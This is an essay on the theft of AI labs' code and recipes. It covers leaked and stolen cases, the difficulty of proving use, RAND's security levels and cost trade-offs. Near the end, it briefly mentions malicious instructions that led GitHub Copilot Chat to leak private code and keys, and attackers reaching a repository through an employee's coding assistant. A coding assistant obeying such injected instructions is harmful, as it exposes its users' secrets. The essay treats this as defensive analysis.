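If there are 50 choices, the options in each differ by 2%, and accuracy improves from 80% to 90%, the multiplier is 1.02⁵, or about 1.10. That would save $47 million on a $500 million run. If the options differ by 5%, the multiplier is 1.28 and the saving is $108 million. Both savings are probably too high, because most test errors occur between nearly equal options, where a wrong choice does little harm. The gains from different choices may also overlap.

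The measurements mainly affect data, model design and training recipes. They have less effect on pretraining frameworks and inference stacks, because engineers can time those directly without a predictive test.

A more serious objection is that the public methods are already good. A thief can download the DataDecide models and try out new measures on them without training anything. But the largest of those models took about 7 × 10²⁰ operations to train, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is about 94,000 times as high. Nothing published shows which tests on small models predict how well a frontier model will handle hours of work with tools. With a lab's records of its large runs, a thief could check which of the lab's tests on small models had predicted the results correctly.

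The measurements are worth more than the harness to a thief who trains large models, provided the records come with them. Without the records, a list of tests would still show what the lab relies on, but the thief would have to trust the lab's judgment. Someone who only wants to get more out of a finished model would prefer the harness, but can get most of that benefit for free.

### Harness, test items and measurements on the five tests

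| Test | Harness | Private test items | Small-scale measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the public equivalent | Small, perhaps moderate for long agent sessions | Moderate, since many public tests are worn out but a rival can write its own | Small for billion-weight models, probably large at the frontier |
| Share of the value in the code | Medium, because the model's training also matters | High | High with records of large runs, medium without |
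| Portability | Medium: the ideas transfer, but links to the lab's cluster do not | High | Medium, because the best test varies with the data, model size and goal |
| Shelf life | Months | Until the items spread or models solve nearly all of them | Probably years for the records, less for particular tests |
| Use as a step to further theft | Medium to high, if it holds access keys or can reach unreleased models | Low | Low |

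## What has been taken from AI companies so far

Thieves, security researchers and accidents have exposed private material from several AI companies, and fairly detailed public records exist for four cases. There is no public evidence that anyone used any of this material to build a better model.

| Case | Material | Closest codebase | Known gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Linwei Ding | More than 2,000 pages on chips, networking and cluster software | The layer beneath pretraining frameworks and inference stacks | None |
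| xAI, Xuechen Li and OpenAI | xAI's codebase, according to xAI | Reinforcement-learning infrastructure, after xAI narrowed its claim | None |
| Hacktron and OpenAI | Access to the monorepo | Unclear, possibly several | A $6,500 reward for reporting the flaw |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | More than 500,000 lines of source code | Harness code, a relative of evaluation tooling | None |

### Google and Linwei Ding

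Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on technology for its AI supercomputers. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

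The documents described how Google's computing clusters work. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and of its systems built on graphics chips. They also covered the software that lets chips communicate and carry out tasks, the software that coordinates thousands of chips as one supercomputer, and SmartNIC, a network card Google designed for fast communication.

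Pretraining frameworks and inference stacks run on top of this layer. The Justice Department's list includes no training recipes, data filters or model weights. It refers to detailed information about the software, which may not include a working copy. Someone with these pages would learn how Google organises a cluster but would probably still have to write much of the code. The TPU details would be of little direct use to a company without TPUs, though they could help one designing its own chips.

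Ding had a plan for the material. In 2023 he founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to build systems for training large models. One of its documents mentions experience with Google's 10,000-chip platform and continues, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Free frameworks can now handle training runs on about 30,000 chips, so a company with the same plan today would have less reason to want Google's documents.

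In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand, but Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

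There is no sign that Zhisuan ever built its supercomputer. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury he had "intended to do stuff that he never actually did". Ding was arrested in March 2024, about three months after the download, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV. He had little time to build anything, so his failure is weak evidence about what the documents would have been worth to a company with money and engineers.

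Ding's prison sentence is also a poor guide to the value of what he took. In September Judge Chhabria gave him a year less a day. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. American sentencing guidelines raise the range as financial loss increases, so a range that low suggests the court counted little or no loss. But Google still had its own copy of everything, and its loss would be hard to estimate without a competing product. A thief's gain can also be very different from the victim's loss.

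### xAI, Xuechen Li and OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleged that a senior engineer, Xuechen Li, copied its codebase. Li intended to join OpenAI, and xAI sued each of them separately. In the case against OpenAI, it claimed that OpenAI had poached employees and encouraged them to steal confidential information, including source code. A full codebase could include framework code and recipes for every stage of training, but the case ended before the court examined what Li had taken.

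Judge Rita Lin first dismissed xAI's trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI had three weeks to amend its complaint and asked for a six-month pause to look for evidence. Lin refused on the grounds that xAI should have investigated before suing, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

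The amended complaint was much narrower and focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), xAI argued that OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and post-training, two areas Li understood. xAI said OpenAI knew its next ChatGPT update could not compete on complex reasoning, so it wanted secrets related to Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

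On 15 June Lin dismissed this version too. She wrote that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that nobody could infer from such a request that OpenAI had pushed Li to leak anything confidential. This time she did not let xAI amend its complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired any xAI secrets.

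When an American court dismisses a case at this stage, it has found that the allegations would not support the claim even if they were true. Lin therefore did not rule on whether Li had copied the codebase, which remains an allegation, and nobody searched OpenAI's repositories for xAI's methods. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or anyone else used the code.

xAI's choice of secrets is still of some interest. Out of everything in its codebase, it named reinforcement learning and post-training as the methods a leading rival would want. These are also areas where a presentation could give away a useful recipe, whereas nobody could explain a whole pretraining framework in a job interview. But the choice also suited the lawsuit, since xAI needed a secret that Li understood and that OpenAI might plausibly lack. The claim that OpenAI was behind is open to doubt as well, because it had released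 the first widely used reasoning model ten months before Grok 4.

### Why it is hard to prove that a model used stolen code

In an ordinary software case, a company can compare two programs line by line, and a copied comment or an identical mistake is good evidence of theft. But a trained model does not contain the code that produced it. Its weights result from a very large number of small updates, and no part of them is recognisable as the product of a particular learning-rate schedule. Two quite different training recipes can also produce models that behave similarly.

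Stolen text is easier to trace than stolen settings because models memorise some of their training text. A lab could question a rival's model to check whether it had memorised the lab's private test items, using the method OpenAI used with SWE-bench Verified. This method could not show whether the rival had copied a batch size or a filter threshold.

A sudden improvement in a rival's model is weak evidence of theft. A modest stolen technique might put its user only a month ahead, and release dates can easily vary by more than that. Larger jumps are ambiguous too. In Ho's example, GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 with far less computation. OpenAI's own research could easily explain that, but an outsider with only the scores and compute estimates could not rule out other explanations.

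Finding the same settings in both companies' files would be better evidence, but it could still be a coincidence. Suppose a stolen recipe has ten settings, each with five equally plausible values. The chance of another lab independently choosing all ten is

(1/5)¹⁰,

or about one in ten million. If eight of the settings are published defaults that everyone uses, only the other two count as evidence, and the chance of a match rises to one in 25. Labs do use many of the same published methods, so a court would have to know which settings were unusual before it could draw any conclusion.

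The victim would also need to see the rival's files. In American civil cases, a company usually gets access to its opponent's internal records only after its complaint survives a motion to dismiss. But the complaint needs specific facts, which may be in those records. xAI never got past the motion to dismiss. Without this rule, though, a company could sue a competitor just to look through its code.

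Some uses of stolen material would leave almost no evidence. A rival that reads a lab's notes on failed experiments can avoid repeating those experiments. Its repository would contain no copied code or suspicious settings, and the only effect would be that it spent less on computing.

Copying is easier to prove than use because uploads and downloads leave records. Ding's case depended on documents in his cloud account, and the jury could convict him of theft without evidence that the documents had improved any model. A theft conviction therefore may not show how useful the stolen material was.

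### Hacktron and OpenAI's repository

In 2026 Hacktron's researchers got into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and used one of them to reach OpenAI's monorepo. Press accounts disagree about the month. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, dates the events to June, but Hacktron's own post, *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), dates them to 25 July. June can't be right, because the researchers used Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July.

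Accounts also differ on what the researchers saw. Mint, which carried the Wall Street Journal's story, says they could read files, but Hacktron says it had the employee's coding assistant propose the change without accessing any internal code. OpenAI found "limited reads" of private-repository metadata and code changes. These accounts may be compatible, since the assistant probably had to read something in the repository to propose the change, even if the researchers never looked at it.

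The proposed change was number 1,186,742. GitHub, which hosts the repository, numbers proposed changes and issue reports in one sequence, so there had probably been more than a million of the two together. The people who described the monorepo to Reuters called it dense and complicated, and thought this may once have deterred some attackers. AI agents can now search that much material, so an intruder no longer needs weeks of reading to find a few valuable settings.

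The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources said the monorepo contains algorithmic secrets that make OpenAI's models faster and more efficient. These could be inference kernels, training recipes or both. OpenAI replied that the monorepo lacks the weights and critical model details. Both accounts could be true, because a good optimiser or scheduling program can save a lot of computation without revealing the details of any particular model. But OpenAI has an interest in playing down the exposure, and outsiders can't check either account.

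Hacktron's only known gains were publicity and a $6,500 reward. OpenAI said the reward was for reporting a flaw on its own side and that part of the testing was outside the rules of its reward programme. The reward therefore does not show what the code is worth, and neither does the $25,000 that TeamPCP wanted for Mistral's files show what those were worth. A thief with the same access could have copied as much of the code as possible before anyone noticed, which Hacktron deliberately did not try to do.

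### Claude Code

Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code on 31 March 2026. Unlike the other cases, this one exposed a large body of a frontier lab's code to everyone, including its direct rivals, and rewrites of the code followed.

Almost all of what was taken was the harness for a finished product. It contained no model weights and would not have helped anyone pretrain a model.

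A rival could still learn from how Anthropic handled problems that every coding assistant has, such as when to shorten a long conversation and what to keep. Some of this was never very secret, because Claude Code runs on customers' computers and anybody can watch which commands it issues. The source code would have saved rivals some guesswork, especially about rare cases that an ordinary user might never trigger.

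The rewrites make any benefit harder to trace. Copyright protects a program's text but not its general methods, so a developer who studies the code and writes a new version in another language may be able to keep many of the ideas. A rival could also adopt a single idea without copying any code, and the change would look much like the improvements that developers of coding assistants regularly make on their own.

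There appears to be no public evidence that a rival's product improved because of the leak. Running the old and new versions of a rival's harness with the same model would be a better test than comparing scores from before and after March, because the models inside these products were improving too. That test would measure how much the harness had improved, but it would not show whether the improvement came from Anthropic's code.

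The leak was public, so it gave no competitor an advantage over the others, though Anthropic may have lost part of its lead over all of them. A company that had stolen the same code secretly could have kept the benefit to itself. The lack of a visible winner is therefore weak evidence of what one buyer would have paid for exclusive access.

### Thieves take what they can reach

Access explains much of what was taken in these cases, so they are not a reliable list of what thieves want most. Ding worked on supercomputing infrastructure and took documents about it. xAI's narrowed claim was about techniques that Li already understood. Hacktron reached the monorepo because one employee had connected a coding assistant to it, and no thief chose Claude Code as a target.

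Ding's case has the best evidence of a deliberate choice, since the documents he took matched his plan to build a supercomputer. But he was one person with a particular business in mind. An engineer who wanted to sell training data might have taken the data filters instead of documents about network cards.

The distillation campaigns that Anthropic alleges may be a better guide to what rivals want, because anyone querying a public model can choose what to ask about. But a rival could not get a faster pretraining framework by asking Claude questions, so those campaigns would not show how much rivals want one.

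Several other intruders have reached conversations instead of code. NDTV reported that in 2023 an outsider took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI. OpenAI said the intruder had accessed only Slack channels open to the whole company. In late October 2026, the startup Cathedral Systems claimed to have reached Anthropic Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic user account records. Earlier that month, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

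These three cases show that a recipe can leak without anyone copying a repository. However, the last two are a claim and a criminal charge, and none shows that a thief preferred conversations to code. A count of stolen codebases would not include a stolen message about why a large training run failed.

### Thefts that nobody notices

The public record includes only thefts that were discovered and disclosed. Ding began uploading files in May 2022 and could still download them in December 2023. Hacktron tested other companies in the same project and says it knows of only one, Shopify, that detected the activity. Hacktron sells security services, and other companies may have noticed without telling it. Still, the researchers reported their work to OpenAI, which a real thief would not do.

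Large thefts are probably easier to notice than small ones. For each kind of code, the number of thefts on the public record is roughly

attempts × chance of success × chance of discovery.

The table uses invented numbers to show how misleading this can be. In this example, thieves try to steal recipes twice as often as frameworks, but fewer employees have access to the recipes, and copying a short file is less conspicuous.

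| | Recipes | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 50 |
| Chance of success | 20% | 40% |
| Successful thefts | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of discovery | 10% | 30% |
| Thefts on the public record | 2 | 6 |

The public record probably overstates thieves' interest in frameworks relative to recipes, because an employee can memorise a few settings and leave no record of copying them. For example, thieves could try for recipes twice as often as frameworks, while the public record shows three times as many attempts on frameworks. The real percentages are unknown, and the bias could be smaller than in this example.

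The same bias affects the evidence about gains. Discovery often ends a thief's plans, as it did Ding's, so known thieves are disproportionately those who had no time to benefit. A competent lab that had quietly used a stolen recipe would have good reason to present the result as its own research. The lack of a proven case is therefore weak evidence that recipes are not worth stealing.

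## What it would take to protect code as closely as model weights

A lab can keep its model weights in a few places and limit outbound bandwidth so that they can't be copied out quickly, but it can't do the same with code that hundreds of people read and change every day. To protect a training recipe as closely as the weights, a lab would have to restrict how its researchers work, so it would need to choose which repositories justify those restrictions.

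### Why protection for weights does not carry over

At all but the lowest of RAND's five levels of protection for weights, the weights stay on servers and off laptops, which rules out many attacks on employees' machines. But engineers usually need a working copy of the code on those machines. They also discuss it in chat and show it on screens in meetings.

Limiting bandwidth doesn't do much to protect code either. At one gigabyte a day, a file of weights would take years to copy, but a 50-megabyte repository of training recipes would take 72 minutes. A bandwidth limit also can't stop an employee who remembers the important settings from taking them elsewhere.

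Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights. They took 38 from the report on weights and added six:

- watching or listening from outside a building
- bugging a room
- reading over someone's shoulder
- drawing a researcher out in conversation
- getting information from a former employee
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets

In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, testers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking, and succeeded in 91% of attempts. A page of settings is short enough to steal this way, unlike a file of weights.

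The number of people with access also matters. Suppose each of n people has an independent chance p of leaking a recipe in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person with access has a 0.1% chance of being compromised (an invented figure), the chance that at least one is compromised is 95% for 3,000 people and 2% for 20. If every copy needs two people's approval, two of the 20 would have to be compromised, and the chance falls to about 0.02%. These figures assume the risks are independent, but in reality one fault in the repository's software could expose everybody's access at once. A two-person rule also can't stop someone from describing what they have already read.

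### RAND's five levels

RAND based its insight security levels (ISLs) partly on the judgment of 20 experts. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed in writing. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Participants judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and which defences would work. The researchers turned the answers into scores and compared them to find levels that were too weak or too strong.

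These are structured opinions, and nobody has tested the levels against real attacks. RAND lists four security engineers, four security leaders and three human intelligence specialists among the participants, but only one AI researcher. The group was therefore better placed to judge the threats than to judge how much the defences would harm research.

Each level is meant to stop the attacker class with the same number, from amateurs (OC1) to top-priority state operations (OC5). The levels are cumulative and add to the protection a lab already gives its weights.

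| Level | Main measures for a repository | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Multi-factor login, monitoring of laptops and servers | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Need-to-know sharing, access by role, encrypted laptops, exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people, logged transfers, no personal devices or USB sticks | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two-person access to the most sensitive material, production networks cut off from the internet | Heavy |
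| ISL5 | Physically isolated facilities, staff who work in only one top compartment, no remote work | Severe, possibly including living on site |

RAND illustrates the levels with an invented company. Dr Chen, who works on data there, needs to know how the efficiency of the company's training recipe depends on the training text. With no compartments, a colleague posts the whole recipe in a shared Slack channel and she downloads it to her laptop.

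At ISL1, Dr Chen opens the training team's repository and reads the recipe herself. The company encrypts and logs its communications, but a thief with any employee's login could read the same files.

At ISL2, an employee who wants to know how efficiency varies with the data can't open the repository. She asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary. This protects the recipe only as long as managers use good judgment about what to share.

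At ISL3, the recipe is in a compartment codenamed ALPINE, and Dr Chen works in another, SUMMIT. Someone cleared for ALPINE sends Dr Chen a summary through a logged channel, leaving out the techniques and settings. Monitoring software raises an alert because nobody has sent anything from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. An insider who tried to collect secrets from several teams would leave a trail of logged requests.

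At ISL4, two people have to approve the transfer. A thief who controlled every server in SUMMIT could read the summary but not decrypt ALPINE's files. The company puts a unique mark in Dr Chen's copy, and her computer tracks any document she makes from it. ISL4 also includes "canary traps", slightly altered versions of a recipe or document that identify the source of a leak. If an altered setting turned up in a rival's files, it could provide evidence of copying that is otherwise very hard to get.

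At ISL5, Dr Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who are not cleared to see technical details. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary inside their secure facility, and a security officer checks it. The summary is then carried on a storage device to a handover point under a two-person rule.

Dr Chen gets much the same summary at every level from ISL2 up. The higher levels make it harder for her, or for a thief using her account, to get anything else. This is a fairly easy case, though, because a summary is enough for her work. If she had to adjust the data and the learning-rate schedule together, she would probably need the recipe itself, and strict compartments could prevent the experiment.

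### The dispute over cost

The experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, the need for compartments and the danger from insiders. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielding against electronic eavesdropping. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most participants from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states.

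Measures that slow down research were also very controversial. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would disrupt research, but they disagreed about whether protecting a particular company's secrets was worth the disruption. RAND's framework leaves that decision to the company.

A company may also have to decide how closely to protect its secrets before it knows what they will be worth, because building secure facilities and setting up staff screening can take years. RAND thinks some measures at ISL4 and ISL5 may be impossible without government help.

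### What labs do now

OpenAI's practice is the best documented, thanks to a November 2026 Reuters story, carried by NDTV, that draws on five people familiar with the company. By their account, anyone with access to the code could read the material in the monorepo, so it would not meet ISL2's need-to-know rule. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories, which might meet ISL2 or ISL3, depending on controls that outsiders can't see.

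The same people said OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. OpenAI and one of them said the company has since restricted access to sensitive work. Three people also said it had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as sandboxes, which employees often modified, but OpenAI says it now reviews them regularly.

Improving security takes people away from other work. In August, according to one source, a senior OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense. Nevo, a co-author of both RAND reports, similarly argued in the 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company may fall behind if it spends heavily on security and its rivals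 don't. Nevo also argued that companies bear only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises their systems. This argument applies less to stolen recipes, because the company loses part of its own lead.

Nevo found the companies' public commitments weak. For models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, Google DeepMind planned only the second of RAND's five security levels, which would not stop criminal syndicates or insiders. OpenAI had committed to no specific measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both policies may have changed since 2025. Such commitments also fit code poorly because they depend on what a model can do, and a training recipe can be worth stealing before anyone has used it.

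*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes much stronger protection. This preliminary draft, dated March 2026, comes from a non-profit task force. It acknowledges contributions from security staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, but does not claim their endorsement. The standard aims to let labs reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. The assets it treats as critical include model weights and the research and software that would help an adversary build comparable models.

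The draft still treats code and weights differently. The weights of the most capable models stay in "Weight Enclaves", where only tested and signed code can run and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth makes the weights hard to copy. Interactive coding is forbidden there, so researchers work on a wider network where they can experiment with code that hasn't passed a full human review. That network is cut off from the outside world, which makes code on it much safer than it would be on an ordinary company network, but the enclaves' bandwidth limit doesn't protect it.

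Even the wider network would be hard to work on. All its access points are in secure areas, which only people with the highest of five clearances, the one for those who look after weights, may enter unescorted. Read literally, the draft would require ordinary researchers to get that clearance or be escorted while they write code. Later versions may change this, but the draft shows how hard it is to extend protection for weights to everyone who works on code.

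No lab appears close to this standard. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says current best practice falls short, and predicts that on the present course AI research will be automated before labs reach the standard.

### Coding assistants and compartments

ISL4 forbids developers who handle sensitive insights from using cloud coding assistants that send data to another company. A lab that relies on such an assistant would have to stop using it on repositories that contain those insights. OpenAI and Anthropic could use their own models, which RAND's detailed wording doesn't clearly rule out.

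A complete ban on AI coding assistants would be a drastic change. In 2025, Nevo cited claims by Google and Microsoft that AI wrote as much as 30% of their code. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged the previous month. This self-reported figure covers all kinds of code. A ban might do less harm in a recipe repository, where the files are short and running experiments accounts for most of the expense. But researchers may also use assistants to set up those experiments and analyse the results.

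An in-house model keeps code away from outside vendors, but it can still expose one team's secrets to another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant with access to a whole codebase could suggest one team's methods to someone on another team who isn't allowed to see them. Training creates a similar problem, because customers might be able to extract some of a lab's private recipes from a public model trained on them. Even at ISL2, a lab should train a model on its most sensitive documents only if the model stays within the same security boundary.

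Attackers can also exploit an AI assistant's access. In 2025, researchers showed that malicious instructions could make GitHub's Copilot Chat leak source code and access keys from private repositories. Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's monorepo through an employee's coding assistant. Prosecutors allege that the engineer charged with hiding a recorder at OpenAI used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

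A safer assistant would have only the permissions of the person using it, work in one compartment at a time and keep nothing afterwards. It would also be less useful, because part of an assistant's value is that it can search more code than a person has time to read.

Compartmentalising code also conflicts with protecting the weights, because a separate copy of the model in each compartment would give a thief more places to steal them from. A single shared copy would avoid this, but its server would receive code from every compartment, which runs against ISL4's aim of minimising shared systems. The server would also need at least as much protection as the most sensitive code it receives. In Thiergart and colleagues' draft, the weights stay in enclaves, and experiments written by models run in confined environments outside them. This protects the weights, but a lab would still have to decide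 which repositories each model could read.

### A sample allocation

As an invented example, suppose 30 people at a lab use a repository of training recipes and 400 work on its general serving engine. If each person costs $500,000 a year and moving a repository from ISL2 to a stricter level wastes 20% of their time, the stricter level would cost $3 million a year for the recipes and $40 million for the engine.

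The thief's saving can serve as a rough substitute for the lab's loss, L, although the two may differ a lot. If K is the yearly cost of stricter protection, it pays for itself when it reduces the annual chance of theft by more than

K/L.

| Stolen code | Thief's saving | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe that cuts computation 1.1-fold, used on a $500 million run | $45 million | 7 percentage points |
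| Engine that is 20% faster for two months, at a large rival | $139 million | 29 percentage points |
| Same engine, at DeepSeek's volume in early 2025 | Less than $0.9 million | Impossible |

If the stricter level cut the annual chance of theft from 10% at ISL2 to 2%, it would be worth the extra cost for the recipes but not for the engine, even if the thief were a large rival. The result depends mostly on how many people have to work under the restrictions. If 400 people needed the recipes every day, protecting the recipes would cost as much as protecting the engine.

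The engine needs one exception, because serving code can help an intruder reach the weights. The lab could move the small part that loads and decrypts the weights into its own repository. A reasonable division would then be:

| Repository | Level | When to relax it |
|---|---|---|
| General serving engine | ISL2 | When public engines match it |
| Code that loads and decrypts weights | ISL3 or higher | Only when the weights no longer need protection |
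| Recipes for released models | ISL3 | When public methods catch up |
| Recipe and logs for the next large run | ISL3, with some ISL4 measures | After the model's release, unless the logs are still ahead of public knowledge |

At ISL3, the software that starts a training run can fetch the sensitive settings only when needed and remove them afterwards. Engineers could then maintain the general framework without keeping a copy of them. For the next large run, the lab could add separate encryption keys, two-person approval and marked copies.

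This would still fall short of ISL4, because RAND's levels also cover people, networks and buildings. ISL4 includes soundproof rooms and approval for foreign travel. Strong encryption on a repository doesn't help much if the people who use it discuss the recipe in an open-plan office. A lab that needs protection against a leading state group would have to change how the whole recipe team works.

### Publishing what isn't worth protecting

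A lab could also publish code that has little value to a thief. Its engineers could then use any coding assistant on that code, since it would no longer be confidential. Outsiders might find faults and contribute improvements, and new employees might already know the software. DeepSeek gained some of these benefits when others adopted its communication package. NDTV reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture because it attracts staff and helps produce ideas.

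Publishing helps rivals too, but not much if a free program already does the job nearly as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights labs should share, and they call the effects of spreading general improvements highly contested. The case for publishing is strongest for ordinary engineering that doesn't enable important new abilities.

The main objection is that general code can reveal the recipe. A routine tuned for layers with 192 experts, eight of them active, reveals part of a model's design. Default values may be the settings from the latest run, and option names can reveal techniques the lab has never announced. The edit history is worse, because it can show what the team tried, when they dropped it and sometimes why. AI agents can find such clues even in a large codebase.

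A lab that publishes code can reduce the risk of revealing its recipe by releasing a clean copy without the commit history, replacing its real default settings and waiting until the relevant model is out. Someone who knows the recipe still has to check the copy, since other reviewers might not recognise a clue. Publication can't be undone, so doubtful files should stay private. In a monorepo where settings and general code are thoroughly mixed, separating them could take more work than publication is worth. But the lab would have to do much of that work anyway to protect the recipe more strongly than the code around it.
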